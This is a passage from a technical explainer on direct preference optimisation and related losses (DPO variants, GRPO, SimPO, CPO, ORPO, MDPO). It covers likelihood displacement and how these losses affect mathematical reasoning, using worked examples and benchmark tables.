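Take $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$ and $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$. If the dot product is 2, the chosen response gains 2C and the rejected one loses 7C, as intended. If it is 5, the chosen response loses C and the rejected one loses 4C, but the loss still falls because the gap grows by 3C. If the two gradient sizes were swapped and the dot product stayed at 5, both responses would gain probability. Yuan and colleagues often observed a larger gradient for the rejected response, the condition under which both can fall.

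Another mechanism comes from how a language model turns scores into probabilities. Lowering one token's score frees up probability, and most of it goes to the token that was already most likely. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 on the scores to push the last one down. The new probabilities are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. The middle token loses probability even though training did not target it. If the chosen solution needs that token, the part of the update that raises the chosen solution's probability has to make up the loss. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and links it both to falling probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses and to trained models' tendency to repeat themselves.

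Training on one pair also affects responses outside it. In an experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one DPO step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It also made responses similar in meaning to the chosen one more likely, but left unrelated responses almost unchanged. With thousands of pairs, these side effects can work against each other. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds displacement on test prompts as well as in the training data.

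### Why mathematics is exposed

Right and wrong solutions to the same problem tend to share most of their tokens, and changing a single token can flip the label. The two pencil solutions from the first section differ in only four digits. One gives 6 × 24 as 144 and the other as 134, and the remaining differences follow from that error.

The solutions are identical before the first differing digit, so DPO's upward and downward pushes cancel exactly there. At that digit, training favours the correct 4 over the incorrect 3, as intended. After that digit, the solutions mostly use the same tokens in slightly different contexts. Training raises the probability of writing "− 90" after 144 and lowers it after 134. Subtracting 90 is the right step in both cases, and the model probably represents the two contexts similarly, so the downward push after 134 also affects the probability after 144.

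Yuan and colleagues' analysis of simplified settings is consistent with this explanation. The dot product for whole responses grows as they share more tokens, while the dot products for individual tokens can be small or negative. The problem then comes from penalising the entire wrong solution rather than only the place where it went wrong.

In *Smaug* (February 2024), Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues linked this drop in probability to similarity between the paired responses. According to Yuan and colleagues, *Smaug* found that the chosen responses lost probability under DPO when the edit distance within pairs was small, meaning that few changes would turn one response into the other.

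Razin and colleagues tested that explanation on two sets of chat data and found that edit distance did not predict displacement. A measure based on the model's internal state did. At each position in a response, the model computes a vector, the hidden embedding, from which it derives the probabilities of the next token. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of these vectors over the chosen and the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

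$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

Razin and colleagues ranked pairs by this score, took a group of 512 from each of five points in the ranking, and trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on each group separately. The chosen responses gained probability in low-scoring groups and lost more probability as the group's score rose. When Razin and colleagues ranked the same data by edit distance instead, the chosen responses gained probability in almost every group.

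This doesn't settle the question for mathematics, because the test included few pairs as close as the pencil solutions. Two chat responses usually differ in most of their wording, and edit distance may matter more when close pairs are common. The link between CHES scores and length may apply better to mathematics. In pairs with high scores, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one, because nearly all dot products between hidden embeddings are positive and a longer rejected response adds more of them. *ChainPrune* (2026) reports that reasoning declines when DPO or SimPO trains on pairs whose chosen solution is shorter, and attributes the decline to gradient entanglement.

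### What happened in Iterative RPO

Pang and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of the training solutions under DPO with and without the NLL term. On GSM8K, plain DPO lowered the probability of the chosen solutions, and lowered it more if the model had first been fine-tuned on them. With the NLL term, their probability rose whether or not the model had been fine-tuned first. On ARC and MATH, it barely rose under plain DPO but rose noticeably with the NLL term.

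The results from the fine-tuned start show how much damage plain DPO could do. The figures are percentages of test problems solved.

| | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, untrained | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuned on right solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| Fine-tuned, then plain DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO plus NLL, one round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Fine-tuning improved the model's accuracy on MATH, but applying DPO afterwards lowered it to below its level before any training. DPO without fine-tuning left accuracy almost unchanged, at 12.4%.

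The comparison is strong evidence that the NLL term helps, but weaker evidence that it helps by preventing displacement. The probability of chosen solutions fell most clearly on GSM8K, yet plain DPO still raised accuracy there by 6.2 points over the untrained model. On MATH their probability did not fall, but accuracy still did not improve. The NLL term may also help because it fine-tunes the model on correct solutions, and on MATH fine-tuning alone scored within a point of the combined loss. That can't be the whole explanation on GSM8K, where fine-tuning first and running DPO afterwards scored almost 13 points lower than doing both at once.

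The model itself generated most of these solutions, so they were reasonably likely to begin with. Pang and colleagues leave open whether the NLL term is needed when the solutions come from elsewhere.

### Changing the loss

Pal and colleagues' own remedy, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference model. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, give the loss as

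$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l) - \lambda \max\big(0,\, -s_\theta(y_w)\big)\Big)$$

As long as the chosen response stays at or above its reference probability, the penalty is zero and the loss equals DPO's. According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues used values of $\lambda$ from 5 to 500. In the three-response example, $\lambda = 5$ gives a penalty of 0.693, which turns the margin negative and raises the loss to 0.816. The penalty isn't divided by length, so it is just as strong for a long solution.

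Cho and colleagues object that training can still lower the chosen response's probability despite the penalty. The logarithm of the rejected response's probability has no lower limit, so pushing that probability close enough to zero outweighs any penalty on the chosen response. In the example, once B falls below about 0.0001, the loss is again lower than at the start, even with A still at 0.1.

Their alternative, Bounded DPO, limits what training can gain from the rejected response. In the margin, it replaces the policy's probability for that response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's:

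$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture is always at least half the reference probability. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the chosen response keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability if every step lowers the loss. Under that condition, the probability of A could not fall below 0.2.

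| Loss in the three-response example | Before | After | Blocks the move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.489 | No |
| DPO plus NLL, A has 1 token | 1.609 | 2.792 | Yes |
| DPO plus NLL, A has 100 tokens | 0.702 | 0.512 | No |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.693 | 0.816 | Yes |
| Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.729 | Yes |

It is less clear that these guarantees improve reasoning. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 0.5B with each loss and measured its accuracy on GSM8K. Bounded DPO scored 29.95%, DPO-Positive 29.04%, plain DPO 27.45% and DPO plus NLL 26.91%. They ran each configuration once, and with about 1,300 test problems the sampling error on each score is about 1.2 points, so only the largest gaps are informative. Still, these results show no sign of the large benefit that the NLL term brought to Llama 2 70B.

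Cho and colleagues also warn that the NLL term can outweigh the DPO term. They calculate that with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, it pushes up the probability of the chosen response at least ten times as strongly. Their calculation sums the NLL over all tokens, but Pang and colleagues average it. With averaging, the NLL term is weaker than the DPO term at the start of training for any solution longer than 20 tokens. Two papers that report $\alpha = 1$ can therefore be using very different losses.

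More recent proposals change other parts of the procedure. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence used to derive DPO with other divergences. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the loss but changes the optimiser to counter the squeezing effect, favouring solutions where small changes to the model's output scores have little effect on the loss.

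### The same effect in GRPO

Displacement also occurs in GRPO, which trains on new solutions from the current policy instead of a fixed set of pairs, but still pushes down the wrong ones. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested this on mathematics problems with three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each problem, they drew 8 solutions, made a single GRPO update from the original weights and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct solutions. On many problems it hardly rose, and on some it fell. They call this lazy likelihood displacement, a broader term than Razin and colleagues' because it includes gains that are too small.

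When Deng and colleagues stopped training the model to lower the probability of wrong solutions, the probability of correct ones typically rose far more. The problems with the smallest gains tended to have wrong solutions that were nearly right, or that reached the correct answer but wrote it in the wrong format. This is more direct evidence than the chat experiments that, in mathematics, similarity between correct and wrong solutions holds down the probability of the correct ones.

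Yet training without the downward push on wrong solutions lowered the average benchmark score of Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B by 1.3% compared with ordinary GRPO. The model evidently learns something useful from wrong solutions, even though training on them holds back the probability of the right ones. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that learning from rejected responses in DPO may similarly help the model generalise better than supervised fine-tuning does. Deng and colleagues therefore keep the wrong solutions but reduce the penalty on tokens where it most lowers the probability of the right ones. Those tokens often match key steps in the right solutions. Deng and colleagues report consistent gains over GRPO on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

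*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that call tools while they reason. It finds that displacement is worse when wrong responses resemble right ones, and also when the wrong responses are ones the model already assigned a low probability.

### When a falling probability does no harm

In their June 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues argue that some fall is to be expected. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before running DPO, so those responses resemble samples from the reference model. Their average log-ratio is then approximately

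$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right] \approx -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

The right-hand side starts at zero and turns negative as soon as the policy changes, so the average has to fall whether the policy gets better or worse. Rafailov and colleagues compared the size of this fall with the quality of the models' summaries, as judged by GPT-4. Quality first improved as the chosen responses lost probability, then declined as they lost more.

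The argument applies less well to pairs built from correctness labels. In these pairs, the chosen solutions are simply the correct ones among the model's samples, and the ideal policy raises the probability of all of them. In the earlier example, where accuracy rises from 30% to 54%, every correct solution becomes about 1.8 times as likely. The probability of correct solutions therefore need not fall unless the model has first been fine-tuned on those same solutions. The steeper fall that Pang and colleagues saw when they started from a fine-tuned model is consistent with this explanation.

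Even so, the probability of a particular solution is a poor guide to accuracy. A 100-token solution with a log-probability of −60 has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶, so nearly all of a model's accuracy comes from solutions that are not in the training set. The effect on accuracy depends on which responses gain the lost probability. If response C in the example is another right answer, the model's accuracy rises from 60% to 99.9%, but if C is wrong, it falls from 40% to 10%. The DPO loss is 0.489 in both cases.

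Razin and colleagues make the same distinction, calling displacement benign if the responses that become more likely are as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are much worse. They produced both kinds by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.96 to 0.27, but variants such as "yes" accounted for much of the gain among other responses. When they trained it to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely. "No" and "Never" have similar representations, so subtracting one from the other removes much of their shared meaning, and the remaining direction can raise the probability of the opposite answer.

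The same thing happened in safety training when Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on preference pairs meant to make it refuse harmful requests. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding a negative log-likelihood term to the loss prevented the fall, and training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further.

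*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) studied chat models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. A higher probability for the chosen responses did not reliably mean better output, while a slightly lower one tended to make output more varied and better on new prompts. The paper proposes two signs that the probability has fallen too far, both based on the ten most likely tokens at each position. A moderate fall spreads probability more evenly among those ten. If it starts to concentrate on fewer of them again, other tokens are displacing the ones in the chosen responses. If the ten tokens' combined probability shrinks, the output is becoming random.

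*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) goes further and treats this spreading as part of learning complex preferences, such as those for general instruction-following. In mathematics, researchers can check the effect more directly by sampling new solutions during training and grading them. The share that is correct estimates the total probability of all correct solutions, including those that appear in no training pair. If that share rises on held-out problems while the chosen solutions lose probability, the displacement is not harming accuracy. If both fall, probability is moving to wrong answers.

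## SimPO and other objectives without a reference model

DPO scores a response by how far its probability has moved from the reference model's, so standard implementations run two models at every training step. In the first half of 2024, several groups published preference losses that need only the policy. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) developed the best known of these, Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), for chatbots, and most of the evidence for it comes from chat benchmarks. Its results on mathematics are less encouraging, although most of them come from models trained on chat data.

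### The SimPO loss

If $\ell_\theta(y)$ stands for the policy's log-probability of a response, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the loss for a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\, \frac{\ell_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \beta\, \frac{\ell_\theta(y_l)}{|y_l|} - \gamma\right)$$

SimPO's implicit reward is the average log-probability per token, multiplied by $\beta$. Averages are much smaller than sums, so SimPO usually uses a $\beta$ of 2 to 2.5, compared with 0.1 in DPO.

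Meng and colleagues average the log-probabilities of a response's tokens because, without a reference model to correct for length, a sum favours short responses. They also argue that the average is close to the quantity that guides a model when it generates text, so training should match use better.

The target margin $\gamma$ comes from classifier theory, where a wider gap between two classes often helps a model generalise to new examples. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, a pair reaches the margin when the chosen response's average log-probability is 0.5 higher than the rejected response's, which makes its typical token about 1.65 times as probable. The loss at that point is still 0.693 and keeps falling as the gap widens. SimPO therefore keeps pushing the pair apart after it reaches the margin, whereas IPO pulls a pair back if it overshoots its target.

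Removing the reference model also removes the KL penalty. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a small learning rate, varied training data and the tendency of large models to retain what they learned in earlier training. In their experiments, the KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small. They acknowledge that, in principle, a model could reach a low loss while its writing degenerates.

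### Three losses on one pair

In the pair from the first section, the correct solution has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −60, and the incorrect one has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −100. The table compares DPO, SimPO and a simpler loss on this pair. The simpler loss uses the summed log-probability without a reference model or margin. The last row gives the factor by which each loss scales its gradient.

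| | DPO, β = 0.1 | SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | Summed log-probability, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the right solution | +0.2 | −1.2 | −6 |
| Reward of the wrong solution | −0.2 | −1.0 | −10 |
| Right minus wrong | 0.4 | −0.2 | 4 |
| Loss | 0.513 | 1.463 | 0.018 |
| Gradient weight | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.02 |

DPO ranks the pair correctly because the right solution has gained probability relative to the reference model and the wrong one has lost some. SimPO ranks it incorrectly because the wrong solution is more probable per token, at −0.5 against −0.6. Under the reference model, the averages were −0.49 for the wrong solution and −0.62 for the right one, so DPO training has narrowed the gap but not reversed it. If only the right solution's log-probability changed, it would have to rise from −60 to above −50 to reverse the gap. By then the DPO margin would be 1.4 and the gradient weight 0.20,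 half its current value.

A model trained with DPO often gives the chosen response a lower average log-probability than the rejected one, even when its implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. Meng and colleagues found this in almost half of the correctly ranked training pairs after training a model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a large set of chat preferences. They cite concurrent work that found a similar mismatch in existing DPO models.

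DPO's reward can rank two responses differently from their average token log-probabilities. This doesn't mean DPO has failed at its own objective, since its loss never compares those averages. SimPO uses the average as its reward, so the two rankings always agree. How much the mismatch matters for DPO depends on how well the average predicts what a model will write, and it does so only loosely. The probability of sampling a complete response depends on the sum of its token log-probabilities, and greedy decoding considers only the next token. Beam search often ranks candidates by their average, but Meng and colleagues used sampling and greedy decoding on their two main chat benchmarks. Their better evidence is that SimPO's reward ranked held-out preference pairs more accurately than DPO's did.

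The summed loss is close to zero merely because the right solution is shorter. If the right solution were the 200-token one, and the log-probability for each length stayed the same, the gap would be −4, the loss 4.018 and the gradient weight 0.98. Training would therefore make very small updates on pairs with short right solutions and large updates on pairs with long ones, which raises the probability of long text in general. When Meng and colleagues removed length normalisation from SimPO, the model began to write long, repetitive answers.

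DPO avoids this because the reference model acts as a separate margin for each pair. Its loss can be rewritten as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)] - \gamma_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \gamma_{\text{ref}} = \beta\,[\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l)]$$

Here $\ell_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's log-probability of a response. For this pair, $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.1 × 36 = 3.6, and subtracting it from the summed gap of 4 gives DPO's 0.4. Instead of this adjustment, SimPO divides by length and uses the same $\gamma$ for every pair.

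### CPO and ORPO

Two slightly older losses also drop the reference model but keep a supervised term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response, much like the NLL term in Iterative RPO. Xu and colleagues proposed Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) for machine translation in January 2024. Meng and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)]\big) - \lambda\, \ell_\theta(y_w)$$

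The first part, the preference term, is the summed loss from the table. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, it contributes 0.018 to the loss for this pair, and the supervised term contributes 60. The preference term pushes up the right solution's log-probability with a gradient of size 0.0018, compared with 1 for the supervised term, so training on this pair with CPO is almost entirely imitation of the right solution. Averaging the supervised term over tokens, as an implementation might, would reduce its gradient to 0.01, which is still more than five times that of the preference term.

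Hong, Lee and Thorne proposed Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) in March 2024. It converts the average log-probability back into a typical token probability $p$ and compares the odds $p/(1-p)$ of the two responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_w - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log \frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right), \qquad p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right)$$

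Here $p_w$ is 0.549 and $p_l$ is 0.607, so the odds are 1.22 and 1.54. Like SimPO, ORPO scores the wrong solution higher. With $\lambda = 1$, the preference part is 0.819 and the supervised part is 0.6, so the two are much closer in size than in CPO. Because ORPO includes a supervised term, developers can apply it to a pre-trained model without a separate fine-tuning stage. Meng and colleagues still fine-tuned first because they found it gave better results.

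### The maximum-entropy derivation

Meng and colleagues justified SimPO by intuition and experiment. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, connect it to a standard problem in reinforcement learning. Their starting point replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi), \qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

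The derivation then follows the same steps as DPO's. One can rewrite the objective as $\alpha \log Z(x) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is largest when the policy equals

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

This is DPO's optimal policy with the reference probability left out. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi^*(y \mid x) + \alpha \log Z(x)$. As before, the term with $Z(x)$ cancels in the Bradley-Terry model:

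$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\alpha \log \pi^*(y_w \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi^*(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

Replacing $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy and taking the negative logarithm gives a loss that needs no reference model. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it is exactly the summed loss in the table.

The derivation therefore supplies neither length normalisation nor the target margin, as Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge, describing both as empirical additions. Neither fits easily into the theory. If length normalisation means dividing $\alpha$ by the response's length, as the paper presents it, the normalising term becomes $\alpha \log Z(x)/|y|$, which differs between responses of different lengths and no longer cancels. With a margin of $\gamma = 1$, the formula gives two responses with equal rewards a 27% chance each of being preferred, and the two chances add up to only 54%. The formula therefore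 makes sense as a way to train a classifier, but not as a probability that one response beats another.

Leaving out the reference model also changes the optimal policy. DPO's formula starts from a model that already writes fluent text and multiplies the probability of good responses, whereas the maximum-entropy formula starts with every possible string of tokens equally likely. Suppose a problem has a billion possible responses, and the reward is 1 for the only right one and 0 for the rest. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives the right response a probability of 0.002%. In the earlier example, where the reference model was right 30% of the time, the same coefficient gave 99.99%.

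SimPO works in practice because it starts from a fluent model and stops long before the policy approaches this optimum. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed dataset and the margin help keep it stable, since training on new responses with an entropy bonus often led to over-optimisation. They also propose that, when the data are fixed, a reference model mainly provides a margin. In a DPO run on a model with 1 billion parameters, the average of $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l))$ over each batch stayed within a narrow range. But individual pairs can still differ widely within a batch. The pair in the table has a reference margin of 3.6, and swapping its two solutions would give a margin of −3.6. The average of the two is 0, but a fixed margin of 0 would not suit either pair.

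### Chat results

Meng and colleagues trained two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, open models from 2023 and 2024. One version started from the base model, which they first fine-tuned on chat data, and the other from the developers' own instruction-tuned model. They trained the fine-tuned base models on existing UltraFeedback pairs. For the instruction-tuned models, they generated five responses from each model to every UltraFeedback prompt and used a small ranking model to pick the best and worst as the pair.

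The main test was AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with answers GPT-4 Turbo wrote. The scores below are percentage win rates, corrected for answer length.

| | Before | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 8.4 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 17.1 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.2 | 12.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
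| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 26.0 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 44.7 |

SimPO leads DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points, well above the standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.4 points for the models' raw win rates. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, SimPO also leads DPO in all four settings, but by only 1.2 points on the instruction-tuned Llama, where the confidence intervals overlap. CPO beats SimPO on Arena-Hard only with the instruction-tuned Mistral, where CPO's answers are about 50% longer, and Arena-Hard's win rate does not correct for length.

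SimPO's advantage over DPO also depends on the data. When Meng and colleagues relabelled the instruction-tuned Llama's responses with a stronger reward model, DPO and SimPO had the same raw win rate of 47.5%. SimPO still led by 5.5 points after the length correction because its answers were shorter.

Two results support the gains beyond these first experiments. A SimPO version of Google's Gemma 2 9B rose from 36th to 25th on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, and in September 2024 it ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In March 2026, Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *IRPO*, reported leads over DPO of 4 to 7 points on AlpacaEval 2, using the same models and training data as the 2024 experiments. (Their own method, also called IRPO, is unrelated to Iterative RPO.)

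### The margin and the cost of tuning

Setting SimPO's margin $\gamma$ to 0 lowered the length-corrected win rate from 21.5% to 16.8% on the base Mistral, but only from 32.1% to 30.9% on the instruction-tuned one. This difference is less surprising given that the tuned margin was 1.6 for the base model and 0.3 for the instruction-tuned one. SimPO scored above DPO on both models even without a margin, so its advantage does not come from the margin alone. Adding a margin to DPO had almost no effect on the base model and lowered the instruction-tuned model's score by 3.8 points, which makes sense if the reference model already provides a margin.

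As Meng and colleagues raised the margin $\gamma$, the reward ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate rose and then fell. This is over-optimisation on a small scale. The larger margins also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses, a form of likelihood displacement.

The right margin also depends on the learning rate. Çağatan and Akgün used SimPO to train the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works well for DPO on this task, every margin they tried led to over-optimisation, and larger margins made it worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO performed much better, and a suitable margin helped.

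This sensitivity can use up the savings from dropping the reference model. In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO used about 20% less time and 10% less memory per GPU than a standard DPO implementation. The time saving is about what one would expect, because updating a model on a response takes roughly three times as much computation as scoring it, so the reference model accounts for about a quarter of DPO's computation. DPO can match the memory saving if developers run the reference model over the data beforehand and store its log-probabilities.

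Jang and colleagues timed a single run at 1.5 hours for SimPO and 2 hours for DPO. They tried three values of $\beta$ for each method, and also six values of $\gamma$ for SimPO, so the full search took 27 hours for SimPO and 6 for DPO.

### The cost in mathematics

The same chat training often made the models worse at mathematics. Meng and colleagues gave every model five worked examples in the prompt and measured the percentage of GSM8K problems it solved.

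| | Before | DPO | SimPO | CPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 33.1 | 42.2 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 67.4 | 64.6 |

None of these models was trained on correctness labels. Their preference pairs came from general chat prompts, and the preferred response was the one a language model or a ranking model rated higher. The scores therefore measure how much mathematical ability survives chat training, not how well SimPO learns from right and wrong solutions.

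SimPO lost accuracy in all four settings, but so did DPO. On the instruction-tuned Llama, DPO lost slightly more than SimPO, so the missing reference model can't be the main cause of SimPO's loss in that setting. SimPO did score 5 points lower than DPO on the instruction-tuned Mistral and 7 points lower on the base Llama, which is more than sampling error would explain on a test of about 1,300 problems.

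The supervised term looks like a better explanation. CPO never lost more than 2 points, while ORPO gained in both base settings and lost about 4 points in the others. When Meng and colleagues added such a term to SimPO on the instruction-tuned Llama with the relabelled data, GSM8K accuracy rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, but the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. However, a supervised term does not always preserve accuracy. RRHF, an older loss that combines one with length-normalised log-probabilities, reduced the base Mistral's accuracy from 28.1% to 4.8%.

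Much of the damage to Llama came from the learning rate. After other researchers reported that the released SimPO models had become worse at mathematics, Meng and colleagues retrained the instruction-tuned Llama at three learning rates and tested each version on GSM8K, this time without worked examples in the prompt.

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 78.5 |
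| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 |

The first 18.6-point gain on the chat benchmark came with a drop of only 1.5 points in mathematics. Doubling the learning rate from there raised the chat score by another 9.1 points but lowered the mathematics score by 19.6. Selecting a model by chat score alone would therefore have favoured the highest rate.

Gemma 2 9B did not show this trade-off. It solved 87.4% of the problems before training, 88.5% after DPO and 88.0% after SimPO, and changing the learning rate made little difference. Meng and colleagues do not know why the two model families differ.

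Jang and colleagues confirmed the problem on Llama 3 8B, where both SimPO and DPO lowered accuracy in maths, general knowledge and logic puzzles. GSM8K accuracy fell from 78.1% to 56.6% with SimPO and to 51.2% with DPO, which uses a reference model. SimPO did more damage than DPO in the other two areas. It lowered general knowledge from 62.4% to 54.6% (58.1% with DPO) and accuracy on logic puzzles from 10.9% to 3.3% (7.2% with DPO).

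### SimPO on right and wrong solutions

Pairs built from correctness labels raise an issue that matters less in chat. DPO's upward and downward pushes cancel on any opening steps that the two solutions share, but SimPO divides each push by the length of the whole solution. Apart from a common factor, each shared token receives a net push of

$$\frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}$$

SimPO divides each solution's log-probability by its length in tokens. When a right and a wrong solution share the same opening steps, the net weight on each token of that opening is therefore proportional to 1/(length of the right solution) − 1/(length of the wrong solution). If the right solution has 100 tokens and the wrong one 200, this difference is +0.005, and training makes the opening more likely. If the lengths are swapped, it is −0.005, and training makes the opening less likely, even though it led to the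 right answer in one of the solutions. Pairs in which the right solution is longer may be common on problems where the model makes mistakes by skipping steps.

One way around this is to treat the shared steps as part of the prompt. Lin (2025), in *MDPO*, does this in Multi-Granularity Direct Preference Optimization, which uses SimPO's loss despite its name. If $s$ stands for the steps already written, the loss is

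$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, s) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, s) - \gamma\right)$$

The lengths now cover only the continuations, and the steps in $s$ receive no direct push at all. Lin builds about 30,000 pairs from the GSM8K and MATH training problems at three levels of detail:

- **Whole solutions.** A solution with the right final answer is chosen over one with a wrong answer, and $s$ contains no steps from the solution.
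- **Reasoning steps.** The model writes several continuations from each point in a wrong solution. If the share of wrong answers rises after a step, that step counts as unreliable. A continuation from just before it that reaches the right answer becomes the chosen response.
- **Calculations.** GPT-4 finds the first arithmetic error in a wrong solution and corrects it. The pair counts only if the continued solution then reaches the right answer.

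The test for unreliable steps is noisy with few samples. If the true failure rate is 50% both before and after a harmless step, the rate measured from 8 continuations at each point will still rise 40% of the time by chance.

Lin compared the method with DPO, SimPO and Step-DPO, an earlier method that applies DPO's loss to individual steps. The comparison used Qwen2 7B, an instruction-tuned model from 2024, and the scores are percentages of test problems solved.

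| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.7 | 54.2 |
| DPO | 81.9 | 54.6 |
| SimPO | 82.1 | 54.9 |
| Step-DPO | 82.1 | 55.1 |
| MDPO | 83.4 | 56.5 |

Lin considers SimPO's lead over DPO consistent and attributes it to SimPO's more direct reward. The lead is 0.2 points on GSM8K (about 3 problems) and 0.3 on MATH (about 15). The sampling error on each score is about 1 point on GSM8K and 0.7 on MATH, so these scores can't show which loss is better. When MDPO is trained only on whole solutions, its loss is the same as SimPO's. That version scored 82.5% on GSM8K, which differs from SimPO's score by more than SimPO's differs from DPO's, presumably because of the data or settings.

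The finer pairs seem to matter more than the choice of loss. Adding reasoning steps to the whole solutions raised GSM8K accuracy from 82.5% to 83.2%, and adding calculations raised it to 83.4%. Each addition also increased the amount of data, so the level of detail may not be the only cause. On Llama 3 8B, the full method raised accuracy from 79.4% to 80.3% on GSM8K and from 30.0% to 31.2% on MATH.

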